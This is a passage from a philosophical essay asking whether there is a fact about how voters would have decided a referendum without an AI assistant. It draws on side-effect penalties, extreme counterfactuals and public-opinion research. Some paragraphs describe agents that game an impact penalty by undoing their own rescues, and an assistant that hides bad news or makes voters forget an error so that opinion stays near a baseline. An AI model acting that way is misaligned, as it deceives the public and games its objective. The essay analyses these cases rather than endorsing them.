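Researchers who build AI agents face a practical version of the same choice. They want an agent to do its job without breaking things along the way, and one method is to reduce its reward according to how far it has moved the world from some baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

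task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

where d measures the difference between the two states and β sets how much that difference counts. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds. Each has an equivalent for the vote.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. For the referendum, that would be what voters thought about pensions on the day of the release. This is an actual fact, which a poll taken then could have recorded. But using it as the baseline means attributing every later change to the agent. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi changes the world from its starting state, and with two of the three measures of difference that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the dish off the belt. An assistant that had to keep opinion near its starting point would likewise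 have a reason to hide a real fall in the pension fund's value, because voters might change their minds if they heard about it.

Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. This corresponds to a fork at the release, except that the assistant is present and silent instead of absent. It solves the sushi problem, because the person eats the sushi either way, but it creates another. In a second simulated world, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, a truthful assistant that had shown voters a serious mistake in the government's figures could get closer to the baseline by making them forget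 the mistake.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a version of a third baseline, which they call "stepwise inaction". It assumes that the agent did everything it actually did before its latest action, and then did nothing. The point where the hypothetical history splits from the actual one therefore moves forward with each action. Because the agent is penalised for each action only once, when it acts, it gains nothing by putting the vase back. With either of two measures of difference, agents using this baseline avoided the bad behaviour in all three worlds where the researchers compared baselines.

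The stepwise baseline is close to useless for the vote. On polling day, it describes a country that has received every answer the assistant ever gave except the last one. The baseline that works best for training an agent therefore keeps almost all the influence that the losing side wants to remove. This is not a flaw in the method, which is meant to discourage the next harmful action rather than to establish what the world would have been like without the agent. But nobody can take a baseline from this research and assume it defines the AI-free vote.

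Perhaps we could get there by adding up the steps. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a comparison at the next moment misses delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on a belt that will drop it later. Their remedy is to run both histories forward with the agent doing nothing and compare them as they unfold. We can do the same for each year of the assistant's life. Let V_k be the yes vote if the assistant behaves as it actually did for its first k years and then does nothing until the referendum. The effect of year k is V_k − V_(k−1), and the five effects add up to

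(V_5 − V_4) + (V_4 − V_3) + (V_3 − V_2) + (V_2 − V_1) + (V_1 − V_0) = V_5 − V_0

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the difference between the actual vote and the vote if the assistant had done nothing since its release. The small steps therefore add up to the same comparison as the early fork, and they don't make that comparison any easier to evaluate. The first difference, V_5 − V_4, concerns a country that went without the assistant for one year, but the last, V_1 − V_0, compares a country that went without it for four years with one that went without it for five.

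"Doing nothing" can also be a bad baseline at any date. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Similarly, if an assistant that supplied most of a country's information suddenly stopped answering, the confusion could be so great that almost anything it actually said would look harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline for the car, such as following the road, but add that this is hard to define in a way that works for every task. In a referendum, the two campaigns would disagree about what the assistant should do as the equivalent of following the road.

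### Measuring remoteness

The remoteness of an imagined scenario is how much of the actual world we must change to reach it. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng found a way to measure something close to this, the distance between a hypothetical case and the cases for which we have data. Their paper *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006) begins with presidential approval in the United States. We can estimate fairly well from past data how much approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same statistical model will also produce an estimate for a rise of 200 points, with no warning that the question is absurd. The margin of error will be wider, but its calculation depends on the model still being correct, and no data exist to check this.

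A case from the referendum shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in every town, between 70% and 95% of voters relied on the assistant, and write u for that percentage. One analyst fits a straight line to the results:

yes vote = 31.5 + 0.25u

Another adds a slight curve:

yes vote = 31.5 + 0.25u + 0.004(u − 70)(u − 95)

The two formulas differ by a term that changes the predicted yes vote by no more than about 0.6 percentage points in any real town, so the results provide little basis for choosing between them. But when u is zero, the straight line gives a yes vote of 31.5% and the curve gives 58.1%, so whether the reform passes depends on that term.

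King and Zeng prove a general result of this kind. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that fit about equally well at a point X* in the middle of the data. If neither has a slope steeper than L₁ and L₂ respectively, then at any other point x

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*|, approximately

The maximum difference between the models' predictions grows in proportion to the distance from the data. Two models may still agree about a distant case, but the data near X* don't guarantee that they will. Looking for a better model doesn't help, because models that fit the data equally well differ only where there are no data to test them.

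King and Zeng use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data, to decide when a question is too far from the data. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board, where each pin is a case. A question inside the hull requires interpolation between known cases, and one outside it requires extrapolation.

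Suppose we have three towns. In the first, 95% of voters rely on the assistant and the median age is 30. In the second the figures are 90% and 50, and in the third 70% and 60. The hull is the triangle with these towns as its corners. A town with 80% reliance and a median age of 55 is exactly halfway between the second and third, so we can interpolate. A town with 75% reliance and a median age of 35 is outside the triangle, even though both figures are within the ranges we have observed, because we have never seen such low reliance in such a young town. A town where nobody uses the assistant is outside the triangle regardless of its median age.

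We can also measure how far a case is outside the hull. King and Zeng divide the difference on each variable by that variable's range in the data, then average the results. Compare an imaginary town with no reliance and a median age of 60 with the third town, the nearest real one. They differ by 70 points in reliance, where the range is 25, and not at all in age. The distance is (2.8 + 0) / 2 = 1.4, or an average of 140% of each variable's range. Any distance above 1 shows that a case is outside the hull.

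Real questions often fail this test. King and Zeng applied it to questions that researchers on democracy had been asking for decades. The data included countries similar enough to an imagined autocratic Poland in 1990 or fully democratic Hungary in 1989, but not to an autocratic Canada or a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996. About a quarter of the observations were close to the imagined Hungary, and essentially none were close to the imagined Saudi Arabia. When King and Zeng switched every full democracy in the data to autocracy and every autocracy to full democracy, only 28.4% of the 5,814 resulting cases were inside the hull.

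### Why there is nobody to compare with

For the pension vote, it is almost impossible to find voters who never used the assistant but otherwise resemble everyone else, because nearly everyone used it. Perhaps 3% of voters avoided it, but they will include many very old people, members of strict religious communities and people who distrust technology on principle. They can tell us little about a 40-year-old nurse in the capital who would have asked the assistant about her pension every few months. We may find another 40-year-old who never used it, but not one who also matches the nurse's occupation, education, income and attitudes to technology. Even a perfect match would have friends and colleagues who used the assistant, so interference would make her vote a poor guide to how people would vote in a country without it.

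People lived without the assistant in the country's own past, and perhaps some do abroad. But the voters of six years ago weren't deciding on this reform and had a healthier pension fund, and foreigners have different pension systems. If we left these facts out of the analysis, the imagined country might fall within the hull, but only because we had stopped measuring what makes it unusual.

The best data would probably come from the months when the assistant was spreading, if some towns got it well before others for reasons unrelated to politics. Researchers could then compare towns that were alike in most other respects. Nobody can create these records afterwards, which is a good reason to collect them while many people still don't use AI. They would be much better evidence about the first months of the assistant's influence than about the fifth year.

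Critics of the 2006 paper proposed other measures of how far a question is from the data, but these rely on assumptions that observational data can't test. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, concede that if those assumptions are correct, their own measures may be too conservative. Someone with a well-supported theory of how information affects votes could therefore be justified in extrapolating to zero reliance. But the answer would be only as good as the theory, and the early fork needs the kind of ambitious theory that Elster's objection is about.

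### Remote is not the same as indeterminate

There may be a fact about how an AI-free country would have voted even if such a country is very different from anything we have observed. If the Moon had vanished last year, the ocean tides would now be much smaller, because only the Sun would be raising them. No one has ever observed the Earth without the Moon, but the question of how large the tides would be has a definite answer, and physicists can work it out.

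A counterfactual can also be close to the data without there being a fact about its outcome. People have tossed millions of coins just like the untossed one in somebody's pocket, yet there may be no fact about how that coin would have landed. We can use King and Zeng's hull to check whether the data can support an answer, but not to establish that there is a fact of the matter.

Still, starting the AI-free history earlier can make the question less determinate, because more has to be specified. If it starts with the campaign, we have to say what voters would have watched and read for six weeks, whereas if it starts at the assistant's release, we have to say why the company failed, whether a rival took its place, which newspapers survived and what the government did for five years. The phrase "without the AI" doesn't specify any of this, and each unspecified detail allows another admissible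 baseline. An earlier start also leaves more time for chance events to change the result. If each year without the assistant carried an independent 10% risk of an accident that would reverse the result, the chance of no such accident would be 90% over one year but about 59% (0.9⁵) over five.

The date when the AI-free history begins is one of the things the question leaves unspecified. A researcher could know the result for every possible starting date and still be unable to say who would have won without the AI, unless the person asking had a reason to prefer one date.

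## Whether the same voters would face the same vote

Even after choosing a fork time and a replacement for the assistant, anyone who asks how the country would have voted makes two assumptions. The first is that voters have their own opinion about pensions, or at least the beginnings of one, that the assistant could have altered. The second is that the same people would have received the same ballot paper. Both are safe for a short campaign on a familiar issue, but less so when an AI has informed the country for years.

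### Opinions people may not have had

Political scientists have had evidence since the 1960s that many voters have no prior view on many issues. In those cases an AI's influence can't be distortion, as people often describe it, because there was no earlier view to distort and so none that a vote without AI would reveal.

The classic evidence comes from a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse reported that their answers were unstable. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews. Ten in twenty would have done so if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

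Converse found that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. The pattern fits a population in which some people never change their opinions and the rest answer at random. On one question, about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas like housing and electrical power, this "black and white" model fitted almost perfectly, and Converse put fewer than 20% of the electorate in the group with real opinions. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed sides.

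If the pension voters are like this, most of them had no opinion about the reform for the assistant to distort, but it could still have decided the result. Suppose 40% of voters have firm views and 45% of these favour the reform, while the other 60% of voters would in effect toss a coin. The firm supporters contribute 18 points to the yes vote and the coin-tossers 30, so the reform fails with 48%. Suppose instead that the order in which the assistant lists the arguments leads 60% of the coin-tossers to vote yes. They then contribute 36 points, and the reform passes with 54% even though nobody has changed an opinion.

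Critics of Converse, such as the political scientist Christopher Achen, replied that most people do have stable attitudes and that vague survey questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992) take a position between the two in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They argue that on most issues, most people have reasons for favouring each side, which they call "considerations". When asked for an opinion, people answer from whichever considerations come to mind. This explains why, on two questions that were each asked twice in 1980, six months apart, only 45% to 55% of Americans gave the same answer both times, when about 30% would have done so by chance.

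It also explains why small changes to a questionnaire can matter so much. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but the figure was 73% among those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question had presumably made them think about fairness. In *Repenser l'opinion*, an extract from his book on public opinion, Zaller (2001) insists that people who give opposite answers on different occasions may be expressing a genuine feeling each time, because they see the issue from a different angle. He concludes that there is no single fixed opinion behind the different answers for any of the wordings to reveal.

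To apply this theory to the referendum, suppose a voter has ten considerations about the reform, six for and four against. On polling day, three of them come to mind at random, and she votes with the majority of the three. Of the 120 equally likely sets of three, 80 contain at least two reasons for the reform, so she has a two-thirds chance of voting yes. If other sources had left her with four reasons for and six against, her chance would have been one third.

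An AI assistant can influence a voter in two ways, by adding to the considerations she accumulates over the years and by reminding her of some of them during the campaign. If the assistant were removed at the start of the campaign, she would lose the reminders but keep most of the considerations. If it had never been released, she would have acquired different considerations from other sources, and Zaller's theory gives no reason to call those more truly hers.

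The only fact about how this voter would have voted without AI may be that she had a particular chance of voting yes. Even if this were true of every voter, the national result without AI could still be practically certain. If ten million people voted independently, each with a 48% chance of voting yes, the national figure would typically be within about 0.02 percentage points of 48%. Real voters influence each other, so the national result would be less certain than this.

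### Does public opinion exist?

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu goes further than Converse or Zaller and objects to three assumptions behind opinion polls: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He and his colleagues went through the files of French polling institutes and found more than 200 questions about education from after the unrest of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. The institutes had begun asking about education when it became a problem for politicians. He argues that many respondents had never thought about the questions, or answered a different question from the one they were asked.

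Bourdieu accepts that organised groups have worked-out opinions, and that other people have deep inclinations which they may not put into words. But he says a headline such as "60% of the French are in favour" reports something that does not exist, a sum of individual opinions that were there before the pollster called. He thinks elections have the same fault, because they reduce to one question what could only be reasonably understood in two hundred.

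Bourdieu's argument is a serious objection to polls, but it does not show that there is no fact about the AI-free vote. A vote is an act, so the official count of 54% exists whatever voters were thinking, and there could likewise be a fact about how people would have marked their ballots after six weeks of news from the public broadcaster. The argument does more to weaken the reason for wanting to know that fact. The losing side hoped to recover a judgement that the assistant had suppressed, but if many voters were only reacting to a question and to the information they happened to meet, the AI-free vote would only record their reaction to different information.

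Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, conclude that an AI system's summary of what a public wants can be a better or worse representation of the collective will, but that this will has no form independent of the procedure used to elicit it. They point out that a secret ballot and a public one can give different results, since secrecy protects people from coercion and publicity makes them answerable for their choices. Neither result has a better claim to be the real will of the people.

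Someone who thinks there is a fact about how people would vote without AI can accept this objection in the case of the referendum, because the procedure is already fixed as a secret ballot with two options. The question is how people would have voted in that ballot, and answering it doesn't require a collective will behind the ballot. This reply works as long as the question is about a particular ballot. An instruction to serve "what voters would want without the AI" doesn't specify a procedure, so the objection fully applies to it.

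### What voters bring with them

Voters also have some stable views of their own. In Converse's own data, party loyalty was far more stable than opinions on any policy. People who had brought up an issue without prompting also gave much steadier answers on it, which began to approach the stability of party loyalty. He called such people an "issue public" and found that different issues had largely different publics. The retirement age probably has a large one, at least among people in their fifties, because anyone can understand two more years of work without following politics closely.

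In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) decided that he had understated how much of public opinion resists influence from above. He mentions racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes as attitudes that American leaders have often chosen not to challenge. He also cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. An assistant might similarly teach people to repeat that the old pension scheme is unaffordable without getting many of them to vote for later retirement.

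Zaller gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls showed no such commitment to Vietnam, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. If so, there was a fact about how Americans would have reacted, and it rested on attitudes that no survey had yet brought out. A voter who has never thought about the retirement age could likewise be disposed to reject the reform as soon as somebody explains it to her. In that case, the assistant's influence is easier to define, because she had the disposition before the explanation.

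Another reply concerns electorates rather than individual voters. If uninformed people err at random, their errors cancel out in a large electorate and the informed minority decides the result. Political scientists call this the "miracle of aggregation". In *The Rational Public*, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that it helps explain why American opinion as a whole is fairly steady and changes in understandable ways, even though individuals give erratic answers.

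Steady aggregate opinion makes it more plausible that an electorate without AI would have produced a definite result, but it is not evidence that the result would have matched the real one. Voters' errors cancel out when they are unrelated, and an assistant that presents the arguments to millions of people in the same order makes their errors related. In the coin-tosser example, the reform failed when the votes cancelled out and passed when the assistant pushed all the coin-tossers slightly in one direction.

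These replies suggest that the distortion picture fits only some voters. A union member who has opposed later retirement all her life had a view that the assistant could have changed. A student who first heard of the reform from the assistant had no earlier view, so we can only ask what view he would have formed elsewhere. That counterfactual is more demanding because it depends on everything he would have read, but it isn't meaningless.

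### An electorate that researchers do calculate

Political scientists already estimate how hypothetical electorates would have voted. In the best-known attempt, *Uninformed Votes*, Larry Bartels (1996) asked whether Americans choose presidents as they would if they were "fully informed". They might do so through shortcuts, such as trusting a party, or their individual mistakes might cancel out. Bartels tested both ideas with surveys taken after the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992.

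Interviewers had rated how well informed each person seemed, on a five-point scale. Bartels compared the votes of better and worse informed people who had similar social and demographic characteristics, and used the differences to estimate how each voter would have chosen with the highest level of information. In simplified form, the chance that someone votes Republican is

P = Φ(I × (x·b) + (1 − I) × (x·c))

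Here x is a list of the person's characteristics, such as age, income and region, and I is her level of information, from 0 to 1. The weights b show how those characteristics affect the votes of fully informed people, and the weights c do the same for uninformed people. Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. Setting I to 1 for everyone gives Φ(x·b), the estimated vote of a fully informed person with those characteristics.

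The two sets of weights allow information to affect people differently. Bartels thought better information was much more likely to make some voters more Republican and others more Democratic than to push everyone the same way. In the pension case, a 35-year-old who wants the scheme to survive until she retires might come to support the reform after learning its details, while a 61-year-old bricklayer might turn against it.

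Bartels found that neither shortcuts nor cancellation fully made up for voters' lack of information. On average, a voter's estimated chance of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. In a later essay, *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels put actual voters' choices about halfway between those of fully informed voters and coin flips.

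Later work that extended the method to turnout found a smaller effect on who wins. Knowing more mainly made people more likely to vote and strengthened their existing leanings, and the few changed votes largely canceled out. The size of the effect therefore depends on how researchers build the hypothetical electorate. Well-informed people may also differ from others in ways that surveys miss, such as being more interested in politics to begin with, so giving a poorly informed voter the same facts might not make her vote like them.

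Still, these simulations show that a hypothetical vote can be worth studying. Bartels's question is defined well enough for other researchers to repeat his calculation and disagree about the method, because he changes only the voters' information. In the simulated election of 1984, fully informed Americans still choose between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. But a party that expected every voter to be fully informed might have nominated someone else, and a president who expected it might have governed differently. The five-point advantage of sitting presidents is therefore an estimate of what they gained from voters' ignorance, given candidates and policies chosen when voters were not fully informed.

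Doing the same for the referendum would mean replacing I with use of the assistant and setting it to zero. One problem is the shortage of people who never used the assistant. Another is that this method keeps the actual ballot, campaigns and government in place. That is a reasonable simplification for a fork at the start of the campaign, but for a fork five years earlier it assumes that the assistant affected nothing in politics except voters' minds.

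### What else would be different on polling day

Turnout is the simplest thing that could change. Suppose seven million people voted, 3.78 million for the reform and 3.22 million against. The assistant had reminded people to register, told them where to vote and, for many, made the issue seem worth the trouble. If 600,000 yes voters would have stayed at home without it, and nobody else had behaved differently, the reform would have lost by 3.18 million to 3.22 million without anyone having a different opinion about pensions. Someone who asks how "the voters" would have voted therefore needs to specify whether she means the seven million who actually voted, including the 600,000 who did so because of the assistant, or the 6.4 million who would have voted without it.

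In an election, the candidates could change as well. Party members who use the assistant to compare contenders may choose a leader they would otherwise have passed over. If she becomes prime minister, it makes little sense to ask how many votes she would have won without AI, because she wouldn't have been standing. We could ask how her party would have done, but it might have had a different programme under another leader. A referendum only partly avoids this problem, because voters often judge a proposal by the politicians who support it.

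The wording of the question may also depend on the AI. Civil servants might put "Should the state secure the pension system by raising the retirement age by two years?" on the ballot paper, choosing the word "secure" because years of the assistant's answers have made solvency the usual way of discussing pensions. Without the assistant, they might ask only whether to raise the retirement age. Zaller reports that three weeks before the Gulf War began, support for a hard line against Iraq ranged from 40–50% to 70–80% depending on how pollsters phrased the question. Voters who have heard weeks of argument are probably harder to sway than people answering a telephone survey, but a small swing would be enough to defeat the reform.

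The ballot might even have offered different options. Revel and Pénigaud give an example of seven voters who rank three alternatives, which here could be raising the retirement age, raising contributions and cutting pensions:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Retirement age | Contributions | Cuts |
| 2 | Contributions | Cuts | Retirement age |
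| 1 | Cuts | Contributions | Retirement age |

If each person votes for one option, raising the retirement age wins with four votes out of seven. If a first choice scores two points and a second choice one, raising contributions wins by nine points to eight. A government that had heard more about contributions from a livelier press might have asked voters to rank all three options. The result could then differ with and without the assistant, even if everyone's preferences were the same.

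Finally, without the assistant there might have been no referendum. Governments usually call optional referendums when they expect to win, and this one may have expected to win because of opinions voters had formed with the assistant. If the government would not have called the vote without the assistant, the literal answer to "how would the country have voted?" is that it would not have voted.

We can add to the antecedent that the referendum took place anyway, but there is more than one way to do this. Suppose that in a quarter of the possible AI-free histories the public is friendly to the reform. The government calls a referendum in these, and the reform has an 80% chance of passing. In the other three quarters the public is hostile and the government calls nothing, but if it had, the reform would have had a 20% chance. If we consider only histories in which the government chooses to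 hold the vote, the chance of a yes is 80%. If we imagine a law that forces a vote in every history, the chance is

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

Hájek's conditional chance gives the 80%, while the interventionist method, which assumes the vote is held whatever the government expected, gives the 35%. For an AI that has to serve the public, 35% seems the better figure, since the 80% leaves out the histories where the public was hostile. But anyone who says "if the AI had not influenced the voters and they had voted on the reform" could mean either.

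### A vote about the assistant itself

These problems are worst in a referendum on regulating the AI. Suppose the government proposes to require a licence for the assistant and have public inspectors examine its answers on political subjects. The company that owns it has an interest in the result, so there is more reason to want an AI-free vote here than on pensions. But if history forks before the assistant's release, the voters have never heard of it and there is nothing to license.

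Asking instead how an AI-free country would vote on admitting such an assistant from abroad may not help, because voters might refuse a product that they would never give up once they had organised their lives around it. They would also know it only from descriptions, which someone would have to write. People who have used the assistant for five years have much better evidence, such as that it helped them appeal against a tax bill and once gave them bad advice about a tenancy. This knowledge comes from the AI and surely affects their votes, but it would be odd to treat it all as contamination, just as it would be odd to require a town voting on whether to regulate its only newspaper to find voters who have never read it.

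It works better to use a narrower antecedent, such as "if the AI had not influenced what voters heard about the licensing proposal". The assistant still exists, people keep their experience of using it, and the broadcaster explains the proposal. This removes the company's most direct opportunity to protect itself, but not any affection for the assistant that its designers deliberately cultivated over the years. The company's opponents would say that this affection was the most important influence. To answer them, we would have to separate gratitude for real help from attachment that the company engineered. Voters might be able to do this for themselves to some extent, but we can't do it by imagining a history that departs from the real one at some point, because both feelings grew out of the same conversations.

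### If the AI is part of what the public is

A deeper objection applies even if the ballot stays the same. Members of a public share topics, words for discussing them and some idea of who is on which side. If the AI assistant supplied most of these for years, it may be part of what makes this public the one it is, and not just an outside influence, as assumed so far. In that case, asking how this public would have voted without the assistant means asking about a different public, whose vote would be no evidence of what this one really wanted.

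Converse gives some historical support for the claim that political groups depend on information. He argues that a nation exists in people's minds only if somebody has told them about it. A study of the Pripet marshes in 1934–35 found that nearly half of the ethnically White Ruthenian inhabitants didn't know the nationality existed, and mostly regarded themselves as members of local communities. It would make little sense to ask how they would have voted "as White Ruthenians". In the pension case, voters may think of themselves as "net contributors" or "the squeezed generation" because the assistant sorted them that way when it worked out what the reform would cost them. Without the assistant, people in those groups might not recognise each other as members.

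The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a similar argument about race in 2019. Courts and social scientists often look for discrimination by asking how someone would have been treated if he had been of another race and otherwise the same. Some researchers test this by sending employers identical applications under names that suggest different races. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this reduces race to its outward signs, such as a name or skin colour. If race is a social category, it also involves the meaning a society gives to a person's neighbourhood, schooling and police record. These can't stay the same while race changes, because part of their meaning depends on race. She rejects the idea that discrimination consists in the effect of changing one separable feature, but she does not conclude that discrimination is unreal.

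Similarly, we may be wrong to treat the assistant as detachable when we talk about "the same public without the assistant." But most of the pension voters were adults before the company released the assistant, and they can remember what they read and argued about then. Nobody in Kohler-Hausmann's cases has a comparable period of life before race. An assistant is also a product that a company can withdraw, so we at least know what it would mean for these same people to live without one.

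A people can also remain the same people when its media change. New Yorkers were still New Yorkers when the newspaper deliverymen went on strike in 1945. Countries that moved from newspapers to radio and then to television changed what they talked about and how, but they kept their laws, their debts and most of their citizens from one year to the next. Similarly, it makes sense to say that a person would have had different politics if she had grown up in another town, and we mean the same person. The losing side can therefore ask how this country would have voted without AI, even if its public life would have been quite different.

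How widely this reply applies depends partly on how long before the vote the history without AI diverges from the actual one. If the voting age is 18 and the assistant came out five years before the referendum, the youngest voters were 13 at its release. If the histories diverge at that point, the same people are on the electoral roll in both, apart from some deaths and migration. If they diverge 30 years before the vote, many voters under 30 would never have been born, and others would have taken their places, because small changes to people's lives alter whom they meet and when they have children. The country could still be the same country, as it is after any change of generation, but the question of how it would have voted would no longer be about the same voters.

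The constitutive objection is therefore too strong for five years of use, though it may become correct for an AI that has informed a country for several generations. A weaker version already applies. Even if the AI-free public consists of the same people, they would have had other concerns and thought about pensions differently, so the actual voters might not accept that public's decision as their own. For example, a woman may have learned from the assistant to see the reform as a matter of fairness between generations. If she has thought the idea over and still agrees with it, she can reasonably deny that a version of herself who never encountered it should decide her vote.

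## The argument that no determinate answer exists

Anyone who asks how the country would have voted without the assistant has to say what replaces it, when the history without it begins and which ballot the voters face. The case for there being no determinate answer is that the question itself settles none of these things, and that different choices produce different winners. In full, the argument is:

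1. The question has a determinate answer only if every admissible baseline gives the same winner.
2. More than one baseline is admissible.
3. When an AI supplies most of what voters know, the admissible baselines give different winners.
4. So when an AI supplies most of what voters know, the question has no determinate answer.

The first and third statements are enough for the conclusion, because baselines can't disagree unless there are at least two of them. Stating that more than one baseline is admissible is still useful, since the most natural objection is that only one is.

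### Why one dissenting baseline is enough

Requiring every admissible baseline to agree may seem too strict. If the reform passes in four out of five, perhaps we can conclude that it would have passed.

The number of baselines we count depends on how finely we describe them. "Voters used a rival company's AI" is one baseline if we group the rivals together and six if we count each of six rival companies separately. Splitting it could turn a minority of yes results into a majority without changing anything about the country.

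Hájek's draft *Most Counterfactuals are False* defends a similar rule. In his example, it is false that if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy. Adding Naples, Venice and Florence to the list doesn't make it true, because Baghdad still "poisons" the whole sentence. An alternative that merely leaves the consequent open has the same effect as one that makes it false. A baseline in which the pension vote could have gone either way therefore counts against the claim that the reform would pass as much as one in which it certainly fails.

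Hájek would call "the reform would have passed" false in such a case, whereas it is indeterminate under supervaluation. The argument works either way, because on both views no fact makes "it would have passed" or "it would have failed" correct.

### Five baselines for the pension vote

Suppose very gifted researchers work out the expected yes vote under five baselines. Campaigns contain surprises, such as a minister's resignation or a bad week for the pension fund, so the researchers give each result a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the possible results follow a bell curve, the vote would be within 2 points of the expected figure about two thirds of the time, and the chance of a yes depends on how many standard deviations the expected vote is from 50%. With a silent assistant, the expected yes vote is 47%, which is 1.5 standard deviations below 50%, so the reform has about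 a 7% chance of passing.

| Baseline | Expected yes vote | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says nothing about the reform | 47% | 7% |
| The company switches the assistant off overnight | 49% | 31% |
| Voters rely on search engines and a rebuilt press | 52% | 84% |
| The assistant only repeats the official leaflet | 53% | 93% |
| Voters use a rival company's AI | 56% | 99.9% |

The losing side can cite the 7% and the government the 93%. Neither is mistaken about the evidence, and more research can't settle the matter because the researchers already know everything relevant about each baseline.

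The five baselines have different expected votes and would very probably disagree about the winner, but a large enough surprise could push all five results to the same side. If the same surprises moved all five votes equally, the baselines would agree only if the yes vote rose by more than 3 points or fell by more than 6, which has about a 7% chance. If each baseline had its own independent surprises, the chance of agreement would be about 2%.

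Suppose the same country also votes on an extra public holiday. The expected yes vote is 60% with a silent assistant, 74% with a rival's AI and somewhere in between under the other baselines. Even 60% is five standard deviations above 50%, so the chance of defeat is about 3 in 10 million. For practical purposes, the country would have voted for the holiday without the AI, whichever baseline is used. But there is still no determinate answer to what share would have voted yes, beyond a range of about 60% to 74%.

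The voters rely on the assistant equally in both referendums, so heavy use of an AI does not by itself make the winner indeterminate. The baselines must also fall on both sides of 50%. The argument is least secure in claiming that they will, because the pension figures are invented and no real country resembles this one. The available experiments suggest smaller differences. Giving up Facebook for six weeks had at most a modest effect on votes in 2020, and people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. If replacing the assistant mattered as little, the baselines would give different winners only in close votes. But the participants in those experiments and the people around them had plenty of other sources, which the pension voters lack.

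### Whether the purpose picks out one baseline

An obvious objection is that we can tell which baseline people mean from why they ask the question. For a voter who suspects the company of slanting its answers and has a rival's AI in mind as the baseline, the chance of a yes is 99.9%, and the other four rows of the table are irrelevant.

This is right when the purpose leaves only one baseline, or several that give the same result. The argument then fails, and the question has an answer. But a purpose can exclude some baselines and still leave others that give different results. Her neighbour objects to getting politics from machines, which rules out the rival's AI and the assistant that recites a leaflet. That leaves the overnight switch-off, where the expected yes vote is 49%, and the rebuilt press, where it is 52%.

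She could say that she meant a country with a decent press. It is hard to know whether she would be reporting what she meant all along or deciding it on the spot. An example from Hájek offers a test. Someone at a party says that all the beer is in the fridge, meaning the beer bought that afternoon. If a latecomer is puzzled, the speaker can explain which beer was meant, and the remark remains true even if the conversation later turns to all the beer in the world. Hájek uses the example against philosophers who say that "If I jumped, I would come down" is tacitly restricted to normal jumps. He thinks nobody could fully spell out that restriction.

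The voter who suspects the company passes this test easily, since she could have named the rival's AI before seeing the table. The neighbour may never have considered whether she meant the press as it is or as it might have been. If she decides only after learning that one gives a no and the other a yes, she is also choosing the answer.

The purpose helps even less with an instruction to an AI. If the instruction is meant to remove the assistant's motive for manipulating voters, any default policy will do, whether it is silence, which gives a 7% chance of a yes, or the official leaflet, which gives 93%. Someone could reply that the instruction is also meant to respect the voters' own judgement, but the two campaigns would disagree about whether voters judge better with the leaflet or without it.

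### Chance within a single baseline

Suppose everyone accepts the rebuilt press as the baseline. The reform then has an 84% chance of passing. Under Hájek's rule that chance undermines "would", the claim that the reform would have passed is still false, because it has a 16% chance of failing.

Hájek supports the rule with two stories from Stalnaker. In one, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and a thief takes it before they see how it landed. One brother insists that it landed heads, the other that it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the other, the thief takes the coin before they can toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says that neither is right unless some further fact favours one of them. Hájek goes further and says that both are wrong, because if something determined how the coin would have landed, the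 toss would not have been a matter of chance.

In his view, a high chance that something would have happened doesn't make it true that it would have. In a million-ticket lottery that was never held, each ticket would very probably have lost, but it can't be true of every ticket that it would have lost, because one would have won.

He also argues from the word "might". It sounds contradictory to say that the reform might have failed and that it would have passed. A 16% chance of failure means that the reform might have failed, so it must be false that it would have passed. He prefers "false" to "indeterminate" because it is determinately true that the reform might have failed.

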